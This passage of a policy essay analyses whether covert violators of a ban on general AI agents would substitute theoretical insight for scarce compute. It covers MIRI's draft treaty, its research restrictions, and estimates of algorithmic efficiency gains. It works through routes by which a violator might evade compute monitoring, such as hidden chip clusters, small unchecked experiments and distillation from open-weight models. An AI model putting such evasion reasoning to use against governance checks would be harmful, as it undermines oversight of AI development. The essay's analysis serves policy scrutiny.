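# Why covert violators of a ban on general AI agents would prize theoretical insight

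## The argument and its assumptions

A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, with little supervision, across many kinds of task. Some researchers want governments to stop the development of these systems, or at least the most capable ones, until someone can show how to control them. A general-agent ban would forbid building or running general agents but leave narrow systems and tools legal.

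Proposals for such a ban depend heavily on compute, the computing used to train or run an AI system, which is measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The most capable systems have needed enormous amounts of compute, and the chips that supply it are hard to hide in large numbers, so inspectors could monitor them. A covert violator (a state, company or group that secretly builds what the ban forbids) would then have to make do with few chips.

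A violator short of chips would have to get more out of each one, and would therefore prize ideas such as better training methods or a clearer understanding of what kind of system to build. Some of those ideas might already be in print, in theoretical work on how agents plan, improve themselves and keep their goals. If so, publishing such work would be more dangerous under a ban than it is today. This argument combines claims that need quite different evidence, so it is easy to accept too much of it at once.

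### What a ban would forbid

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in AI systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly competent but also narrow. Aguirre classes GPT-4 as general but not strong in autonomy or intelligence. He would leave all three systems legal, and he expects "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the properties to deliver nearly everything people want from AI.

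His outright prohibition is narrower than a ban on agents. It covers any model that takes more than 10^27 FLOP to train or that runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Below those caps, a system strong in all three properties needs government approval before training and a documented safety case before release, and its developers bear strict liability, meaning they are liable for harm even if no one can prove fault. The essay's companion website, Keep The Future Human, uses more absolute wording, under which such systems "must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure".

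A second proposal concerns what to build instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the generalist agents that leading companies are pursuing as systems that plan, act and pursue goals across almost all the tasks humans can perform. It proposes an alternative, "Scientist AI", that would help people understand the world without acting on it in pursuit of goals. Scientist AI combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions and attaches a probability to each answer. This is a research plan, not a draft law, but a ban would be far easier to sustain if something like it worked.

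Neither proposal treats the line between tool and agent as firm. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to make a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. Bengio and colleagues warn that bad actors could convert a non-agentic system into an unguarded agent, and ask for technical, security and legal safeguards against this. A violator may therefore find useful material among the systems a ban permits.

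### Why inspectors would count chips

Agency is hard to police. Bengio and colleagues point out that it comes in degrees, which depend on how strongly a system pursues goals, how much it knows and can work out, and what actions it can take. Nobody can determine these from outside a building. Aguirre wants any outright prohibition to have a crisp definition that inspectors can verify, and he accepts the drawback that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

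*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explained in detail why chips make a good point of control. Large clusters are conspicuous because they use so much power, with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips drawing more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Chips can also be counted, their speeds are known, and few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC alone manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML could supply.

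Algorithms do much worse on the same tests. Sastry and colleagues rate them as hard for an outsider to detect and hard for an owner to keep others from using. Once someone has posted a paper, anybody can easily copy it, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. They cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm as a cautionary example.

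Compute monitoring, which means tracking AI chips and checking what their owners do with them, is far from a finished technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as meters on the chips themselves, are also the least mature. It counts gains in algorithmic efficiency among the main threats to the whole approach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, would restrict some research as well as large training runs, because AI could go on improving through better algorithms alone. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored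 sites.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. States enforce the ban mainly through compute monitoring.
2. Monitoring limits how much compute a covert violator can hide.
3. Insight can replace compute: a builder who knows more needs fewer operations to reach the same capability.
4. Insight is easy to copy, and inspectors have trouble detecting who has it.
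5. Published agent theory supplies insight of this kind.

If all of this holds, covert violators would prize insight more than developers do now. Publishing agent theory would also carry a higher marginal danger, which is the extra risk that one more publication adds, given what its readers already know or would soon find.

"Insight" here can be algorithmic or conceptual. Algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that reaches the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Conceptual insight is an understanding of what kind of system to build, and why it would work, before any particular method exists. Research on agent foundations, which uses mathematics and philosophy to study how an ideal agent would reason, plan and modify itself, offers mostly conceptual insight.

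The premises about monitoring assume that the ban works. If it fails and violators can hide as many chips as they like, they have no special need for theory, and the argument does not apply. It is well established that insight can replace compute in training methods. Documents that record insights are easy to copy, but it is less obvious that the skill needed to use them is. The premise about agent theory has the least support, and the conclusion about publishing depends entirely on it.

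Several steps of the argument have already been published. Sastry and colleagues note that extra scrutiny of large training runs could give developers more reason to look for algorithmic breakthroughs, though they add that the incentive is already very strong. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda also from MIRI, say that algorithmic secrets could let developers train powerful models with fewer resources, and that governments and companies may need to restrict what researchers publish. They list as an open question whether blocking access to compute speeds up algorithmic progress. These passages all concern algorithms. Extending the argument to agent theory is an inference that neither Sastry and colleagues nor Barnett and Scher make when they discuss these incentives.

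The conclusion about marginal danger also depends on two opposing effects of a ban that are unrelated to chips. Many researchers now work on similar problems in parallel, so if one withholds a result, another may well find it soon afterwards. If a ban ended most of that work, rediscovery would slow, and a single paper would make more difference to what a violator knows. But a ban would also reduce the number of readers who use the paper to build an agent, since any company is allowed to do so today and only violators would do so under a ban. The danger of a paper depends on how many readers would use it to build something dangerous and on how much it helps each of them. For the argument to hold, the help to each must grow by a larger factor than the number of such readers falls.

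### A simple model

The economics fit in one line:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

We can call these E, C and A, with A = 1 for today's methods. A method that needs half as many operations for the same performance has A = 2, so sixteen chips running it do the work of thirty-two running today's methods.

Suppose a violator needs a fixed amount of effective compute, E*. It can reach that amount with many chips and ordinary methods, or with few chips and excellent ones. Let p be the price of a unit of hidden physical compute, counting the risk of discovery as well as the money, and let r(A) be the cost of finding or acquiring methods of efficiency A. Since C must equal E*/A, the total cost is

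p × E*/A + r(A)

A small improvement in A saves p × E*/A² on chips and costs r′(A) in research. A violator minimizing its total spending improves its methods until the two are equal. Monitoring raises p, which increases the saving from each improvement but not its cost, so the violator buys more insight than it would in an open market.

That result assumes that r, the cost of research, does not depend on the price of chips. In practice, researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need compute. In the extreme case, research consists only of experiments, and r(A) = p × x(A), where x(A) is the compute they consume. A rise in p then increases both parts of the total cost in the same proportion, so a violator facing heavy monitoring chooses the same A as a developer facing none. The argument therefore needs compute and research effort to be at least partial substitutes, and the degree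 to which they are is an empirical question.

If discovery takes many chips, a violator can make few discoveries of its own, but it can read about other people's without using any chips. A shortage of compute might therefore make published results more valuable to it.

Barnett and Scher offer reasons to expect r to be steep for a violator in any case. Ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, and the research frontier may move beyond what human experts can advance unaided. Years of private work may leave public knowledge far behind the state of the art, and violators may lack some key resource. If several of these hold, insight becomes harder to obtain while chips become more expensive.

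### Sixteen chips and a factor of 500

A worked example gives a sense of the sizes involved. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure implied by Aguirre's estimate that about 1,000 of them make up 10^18. Assume that a training run keeps the chips busy 40 per cent of the time. Sixteen of them, the most that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, then yield

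16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

in a year. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy the sixteen chips for some twenty years.

Suppose that training a forbidden general agent takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. This figure is illustrative, as Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training leads to particularly dangerous capabilities. Under this assumption, insight must reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10^26 / (2 × 10^23) = 500.

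The factor falls quickly if the violator can hide more hardware. The table scales up the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen H100s in 2025, about $500,000.

| Hidden H100s | Approximate price | FLOP in one year | Factor that insight must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 2 × 10^23 | 500 |
| 160 | $5 million | 2 × 10^24 | 50 |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 2 × 10^25 | 5 |
| 8,000 | $250 million | 10^26 | 1 (none) |

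A quarter of a billion dollars is a modest sum for a state's secret weapons programme, so the fear of discovery, rather than the expense, must push a violating state towards theory. How much it needs theoretical insight therefore depends heavily on how good the inspectors are. If they would overlook 1,600 chips, the violator needs a fivefold improvement rather than a conceptual revolution.

The required factor depends just as much on the other inputs. A violator prepared to wait three years needs a factor of about 170. For a one-year wait, the factor is 50 if the agent takes 10^25 FLOP and 5,000 if it takes 10^27. The example also leaves out the compute for experiments and for running the finished system. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a frontier model of early 2024 takes perhaps a few dozen chips. The assumed run of 10^26 FLOP is a tenth of Aguirre's cap, so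 his proposal would require official approval for it but would not prohibit it outright. A ban that relied on compute to stop such an agent would need a much lower limit. Aguirre expects that better algorithms may force the caps down over time, or make the amount of computation "largely irrelevant".

### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that insight gains value does not imply the much stronger claim that insight becomes the easiest way to cheat. Nor does that second claim imply the third, again much stronger, that published theory is the insight that matters.

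The model almost directly implies that insight gains value, as long as research does not consist entirely of experiments on scarce chips. But it does not establish how large the gain is. Sastry and colleagues rightly point out that developers already have a strong desire for efficient algorithms, which let them do more with the hardware they own. If AI companies have already found most of the achievable efficiency gains, a violator may not find many more, even with a stronger desire for them.

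Whether insight becomes the easiest route depends on the alternatives. A violator could wait longer or take a greater risk with hidden chips. It could also start from an open-weight model, a trained model whose parameters anyone can download and run. It would then inherit the compute used to train that model before the ban, and would not have to close the whole gap from zero to 10^26 FLOP. A violator could also steal insights. Barnett and Scher observe that companies increasingly keep their algorithmic insights secret for commercial reasons, and they suspect that protecting these secrets gets even less attention than protecting trained models. If insight became more valuable, the result might therefore be more espionage, with little change in who reads published research.

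The model is least useful for assessing the claim about published theory, which is the claim that bears on what researchers should publish. In the example, a violator needs a factor of 500. A paper on training methods can at least report a factor, but work on agent foundations usually cannot. A typical subject is reflective stability, which an agent has if it keeps its goals and ways of reasoning when it is able to change them. A theorem about that property doesn't tell us how many FLOP it would save. It could help a violator only by suggesting a method that raises A, or by showing that a kind of system that needs less compute would suffice, which lowers E*. Both are possible. But a lower E* would not appear in any measured trend in algorithmic efficiency until somebody had built the system, so the record of past efficiency gains cannot settle the matter. Better evidence would be a case in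 which people understood an idea in theory before they had a working method, and the idea later saved a great deal of compute.

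## A draft treaty that restricts research as well as chips

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement without waiting for evidence of that kind. Under it, states would restrict AI research as well as AI chips, with no exception for theory. The draft is the fullest published attempt to deal with a violator who replaces compute with insight.

The agreement targets artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Scher and colleagues define as AI with enough superhuman ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It is not quite a ban on general agents, because people could keep running existing models, including as agents. But nobody could make substantially more capable ones. The United States and China would lead the coalition of member states, and each could veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work.

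The draft has gone through several versions. One appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a conference talk Scher gave in August 2025, described a draft that allowed only eight H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The November 2025 text allows sixteen, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats that figure. When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they left out the appendices that contain the articles, so the November text remains the source for the detailed wording. They still wrote there that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

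### The limits on training

The limits depend on the size of a training run. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on sixteen H100s kept busy 40 per cent of the time, the same assumption as in the worked example above.

| Training run | Rule | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors | 18 days to 5 years |
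| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Over 5 years |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, over 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | Over 6 months |

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is one hundredth of the illustrative run of 10^26. Scher and colleagues set it slightly below the training compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, to leave some room for better algorithms. They describe all these numbers as best guesses.

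The draft treaty limits unmonitored chips to enforce its limit on total compute. Any group of more than sixteen chips must sit in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Splitting a cluster between buildings does not avoid the rule if fast connections link the parts or if they work on a job together. A violator who stays at sixteen chips would need five years to reach the compute limit, and might give up. But if training methods improve, the same five years of computing would produce a more capable system.

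The draft treaty provides one way to notice when methods change. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist, and inspectors check the training code against it. An unfamiliar method in that code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. Nobody checks the code for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a violator could test new ideas in small experiments without leaving such evidence.

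### Why the drafters would restrict research

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that an exception is necessary because better methods could defeat the chip limits gradually, suddenly, or through a different kind of AI.

The gradual threat comes from a long-run trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If that continued, the largest cluster that states could safely leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary home computers after about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. The trend might weaken under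 the agreement, though, if finding better methods takes large training runs.

A sudden jump would be harder to manage, because inspectors would have little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A violator who privately made a discovery of that size could do with sixteen chips what used to take 115, while inspectors kept enforcing a limit that no longer worked. Scher and colleagues worry most about innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or of the compute spent on running a model.

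Their remaining concern is that an approach other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might succeed. They think it would probably need far less compute, in which case the agreement would not hold. This part of their case is closest to the argument about theory. In the simple model, a new kind of AI could lower E* instead of raising A.

Scher and colleagues have much less evidence for their worry about new paradigms than for their worry about ordinary algorithmic progress, which extends a measured trend. They point out that modern AI systems need far more data than humans do, which suggests that people can find more data-efficient algorithms. The human brain does show that efficient learning is physically possible, but not that anyone is close to reproducing it or that published theory would bring them closer. Scher and colleagues also give no example of a rival approach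 that already gets better results with fewer resources. Their worry about new paradigms is still a reasonable precaution against a possibility.

### What Article VIII restricts

The rules on research are in Article VIII. It restricts research that "would materially advance toward ASI" or that would undermine verification of the agreement. This general test applies to machine learning and to every other approach to AI. Four kinds of work appear as examples:

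- improvements to methods for training general-purpose systems, if they would significantly increase capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute required;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

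A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, would classify restricted work as either Controlled or Banned. States would have to monitor Controlled Research and make it available to the division for review. They could not conduct Banned Research, let anyone in their jurisdiction conduct it, or assist or share it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues made this list of prohibited activities long so that a project split between several countries would still break the rules in each of them.

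The ban on publishing covers only Banned Research, and Article VIII contains no test for distinguishing it from Controlled Research. The division would decide which research belongs in each category and could change the categories later. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the Technical Body could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately, but the change would need American and Chinese approval to last beyond thirty days. The article also doesn't specify whether a paper that has already been published can count as Banned Research, so a university could not tell whether its lecturers could keep teaching the transformer.

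### Three imagined papers

Suppose a researcher develops a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that reaches the same performance with a fifth of the compute. If it works for general-purpose models, Article VIII clearly restricts it, though it is unclear whether the division would ban it or merely control it.

Now suppose the optimizer saves 5 per cent. Nobody would normally call that a dramatic reduction, so the example about training methods does not seem to cover it. But in their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI systems more efficient to train. The difference is important because small gains multiply. Twenty-three independent improvements of 5 per cent would together make training three times as efficient, which equals a year of the trend that the drafters want to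 stop. All twenty-three might appear in journals under the wording of the article, but none would under the notes.

The theorem in the second paper proves that an agent with a certain kind of world model can find good long-term plans after considering far fewer options than anyone had expected. If the theorem applied only to routes through a warehouse, the exemption for applications would protect it. But suppose it applies to almost any environment. None of the four examples fits it well, because it does not describe a training method, although the drafters' notes extend the ban to algorithms used when a model runs. Because the examples are not exhaustive, the division would have to apply the general test of whether the theorem materially advances anyone toward ASI.

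That depends on what someone could build with the theorem, which may be unclear even to the mathematician who proved it. The notes add only a little guidance, naming several approaches that states might later restrict. One is "GOFAI" (good old-fashioned AI, meaning programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules), where planning has long been a central subject. The condition is that research in the approach seems likely to lead to ASI, and two competent officials could easily disagree about whether the theorem meets it.

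The third paper, on reflective stability, proves that a self-modifying agent that follows a particular decision rule will never rewrite itself in a way that changes its goals. This result doesn't reduce the compute needed for anything, so it too falls outside the four examples. It might help a violator choose between designs for a self-improving system, but it might also help a safety researcher keep a system's goals from drifting.

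The agreement's purpose is a reason to allow this paper. Scher and colleagues want a long halt partly to give researchers time to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. MIRI also hopes the halt will allow "urgently needed research into the safe design of superhuman minds". But Article VIII contains no exemption for safety research. The exceptions that Article IV lets the Technical Body make for safety evaluations apply to limits on training runs. A proof about self-modifying agents is a central example of the theory whose danger is in dispute, and the division would have to judge whether to allow it.

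Researchers could ask the division for a ruling. The division would need to handle its answer carefully, because if it publicly banned one theorem out of hundreds, violators would know which one to read.

### Checking what researchers do

Under Article IX, each state would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. The agency would also provide a secure channel for people who accidentally find a restricted result. International checks could include interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors from the United States and China stationed inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Article X adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers. It also allows up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in each member state, if the United States and China both approve each one.

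The drafters' best reason for thinking this could work is that there are few leading AI researchers. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences. If several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs for a secret government laboratory, a foreign intelligence service would have a fair chance of noticing. The International Science and Technology Center is a precedent for keeping track of specialists by helping them. Starting in 1994, it found peaceful work for Soviet nuclear scientists who might otherwise have sold their skills.

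A theory-led project would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues admit that developing an alternative kind of machine intelligence might need only "a few researchers and commonly available hardware". Their estimates are also based on AI company staff and conference attendance, so they may miss a logician who works on self-modifying agents. Their detection methods would therefore have the least evidence in the area where they most fear a cheap new approach. In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described its methods as a "kitchen sink approach".

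Restricting publication matters more because inspectors probably can't reliably find small research groups. Keeping the most useful results out of circulation might be one of the few measures that affect a small covert project at all. But it helps only if someone can identify those results before they are published, and the planning theorem and the proof about self-modification suggest that this would be difficult.

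Tracking people would also become less useful if AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then have to work out what existing models were doing on chips that people may legally use. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to be a serious problem.

### Knowledge that nobody can withdraw

Barnett, one of the four drafters, has since described fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to impose such an agreement. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he rates how easily governments could reverse each one, and judges five "almost impossible" to reverse. Three of these concern future models: the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of models that can operate autonomously. The other two are continued algorithmic progress and the arrival of new paradigms, a category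 in which he also includes gains from running models for longer.

By comparison, Barnett rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse. The contrast makes sense, because inspectors can at least try to find and seize a chip, while a government cannot make researchers forget a method. The ratings are judgements, not measurements, and Barnett helped write the agreement. Timing is also a problem, because Article VIII would apply only once the agreement came into force. If theory is dangerous under a ban, some of the danger would come from papers published before then, which a violator could still read.

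Barnett also distinguishes the failure of research restrictions from the algorithmic progress that results. He rates failed restrictions as difficult to reverse, but not almost impossible. A state could repair a weak inspection system after discovering a secret laboratory, but it could not take back what the laboratory had learned. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. He cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the compute required by a factor of between three and sixty each year.

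Yet Barnett does not ask governments to restrict publishing now. He recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring technology, following the capabilities of AI systems and beginning diplomacy. He presents these as relatively undemanding ways to keep the option of restraint open. Research restrictions would be far more burdensome, and the case for imposing them before any agreement would have to rest on the particular results in question. As one example of published work that could undermine compute monitoring, he notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish efficient methods of distributed training, in which separate clusters cooperate on a single run. It is much easier to see how these methods could help someone evade a ban than how a theorem about an ideal agent could.

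### Science, surveillance and free speech

The most immediate objection to Article VIII is that it would stop useful science. Scher and colleagues reply that limits on chips alone would not halt progress. They hope the research restrictions can be fairly narrow, with "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if they must be broader within the field.

Their reply shows why an agreement might need some rule about research, but it does not justify a rule broad enough to catch unknown paradigms. Their notes list brain-inspired AI and connectomics among the approaches for possible restriction. Connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, is a branch of neuroscience with many uses outside AI. The more seriously states took the threat of a new paradigm that needs little computing power, the further they would have to extend their controls into other sciences, so it is hard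 to see how the drafters could have both narrow restrictions and broad protection against surprises.

Other critics may object to governments interviewing scientists and recording where they work. Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. To limit the danger, they propose narrow legal authority, transparency, control by several countries and non-invasive verification methods. They also argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. That argument will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but for those who think it distant or impossible, the surveillance has definite drawbacks and only a speculative benefit.

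Restricting research raises a free speech problem, at least in the United States. The drafters' main precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons and the production of fissionable material secret by default. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without government documents. Officials can release whatever they judge safe. Article VIII would similarly have the Research Controls division decide, from day to day, which research is restricted.

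American courts have never settled whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional. They came closest in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The case had only reached a district court when the government dropped it as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute. Other courts may consider the district court's decision but do not have to follow it. Scher draws a similar lesson from *Bernstein v. United States*, a challenge to export controls on cryptography that is often cited for the principle that computer code is protected speech. That case reached an appeals court but also left no strongly binding precedent. Scher concludes that the legality of such bans remains ambiguous, and he doesn't claim that the courts would uphold Article VIII.

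The drafters also say that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a measure, not that it will work. The nuclear rule was easier to follow than Article VIII because it defined secret information largely by subject, so a physicist could usually tell whether a paper concerned weapons or fissionable material. Article VIII defines restricted research largely by its consequences. A mathematician with a new theorem about self-modifying agents would have to predict what other people might build with it, perhaps many years later, to know whether the rule applied to her.

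## How much computing better algorithms have saved since 2012

When Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research, they rely heavily on the claim that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same rate to show why monitoring would have to keep expanding. If a model took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, a developer could match it with about 1,000 in 2024.

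The estimate comes from research on language-model pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining is a good test case because researchers have studied the effect of better algorithms there in unusual detail, and their work shows that insight can replace compute on a large scale. But recent experiments suggest that much of the saving went to developers whose training runs kept growing, and a covert violator's runs would not grow that way.

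### Measuring the saving

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated how much less compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019, developers could match it with 44 times less compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

Researchers call such a factor a compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of the size of the training run. Suppose a developer trains a model by an old method, using C FLOP. If a new method reaches the same performance with only

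C / f(C)

then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of the new method at that size. A method with f(C) = 2 halves the computing bill.

If f is constant, the new method saves the same proportion of compute in a run of any size. If f grows with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, which might save half the compute in a small run and 99 per cent in a very large one. The simple model of a violator's costs used a single number, A, for algorithmic efficiency, so it assumed that f was constant for every improvement.

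Nobody in 2012 trained a 2012 design with a 2023 budget, so researchers estimate f by working backwards from the published scores of old models or by rebuilding the old methods and testing them. Working backwards gives answers that depend a good deal on the performance target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the pace estimated by Hernandez and Brown could vary about tenfold depending on whether the target is easy or hard. Early designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes the advantage of newer designs look smaller.

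### Estimates from past models

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law, an equation that relates a model's errors to its size and its training data:

loss = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, N is its number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. L₀ is the error that would remain however large the model became, though most versions of the fit left it out because the data were not enough to estimate it reliably. Ho and colleagues treated better methods as increasing the effective size of both N and D by a fixed percentage each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

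In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the ends of that interval, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 6.3 or 1.8 each year.

Projecting the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a compute saving of about 22,000-fold, a figure other writers often quote for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. The largest saving in their data was below 10,000-fold, and they warned that recent methods might bring little benefit in small runs. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. Over the same period, developers increased physical compute about a millionfold, which improved performance more than the algorithms did.

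A later estimate, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold a year. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability. For models that share a training recipe, they assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give a factor of about 6.

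The weak point is k, which Ho, Denain and colleagues could estimate only from three families of Llama, Meta's open models, with four models in each. Using one family alone would give a rate of fourfold a year, and using another would give twentyfold. The full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. The equation also implies that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The researchers say this may be false and that they lacked the data to test it.

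Scher himself has since given up the threefold figure. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he took models released between 2023 and 2025 and a series of scores on a composite of ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line to the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on a mean that gives more weight to the scores he trusts most. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

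Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Scher's method looked unreliable because its results varied so much. In Scher's main table, they range from twofold a year for one score to 30,000-fold for another. Shah first blamed two models whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute. When Scher removed them, the mean fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah accepted that his explanation was wrong. He still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, but he agrees that threefold is too low for what Scher was measuring.

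Scher measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can match a capability once somebody has reached it. This includes the effects of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a better one. A violator trying to copy a system that existed before the ban might well progress at Scher's rates, but those rates would be too optimistic for a violator trying to build something nobody has built before, because it would have no better model to distil.

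Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed all these estimates in a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. His best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". For example, his 2024 model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and he concedes that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

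### Rebuilding the old methods

Statistical estimates like these cannot identify which ideas saved the compute. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, tried to do so by experiment. In their first experiments, called ablations, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

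Most of the savings were modest. Normalization keeps signals inside the network within a manageable range, and moving it earlier in each layer cut the computing needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimizer cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order by 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) by 1.17. The choice of schedule for changing the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

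Combining improvements also saved less compute than multiplying their separate savings would predict. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute, but it needed only 7.9 times less. For four changes that developers made after 2017, the separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured gain from all four together was 1.33.

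Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design are suited to one another. An old part may do more harm in a modern system than in its original one, so testing parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. Similarly, a violator who combined twenty-three published improvements of 5 per cent would probably get much less than the threefold gain found by multiplying them together.

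### Why large runs gained more

Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes to see whether the gap between them changed. They fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute, after subtracting a loss of 1.9 that they assumed no model could avoid:

LSTM: excess loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: excess loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the gain.

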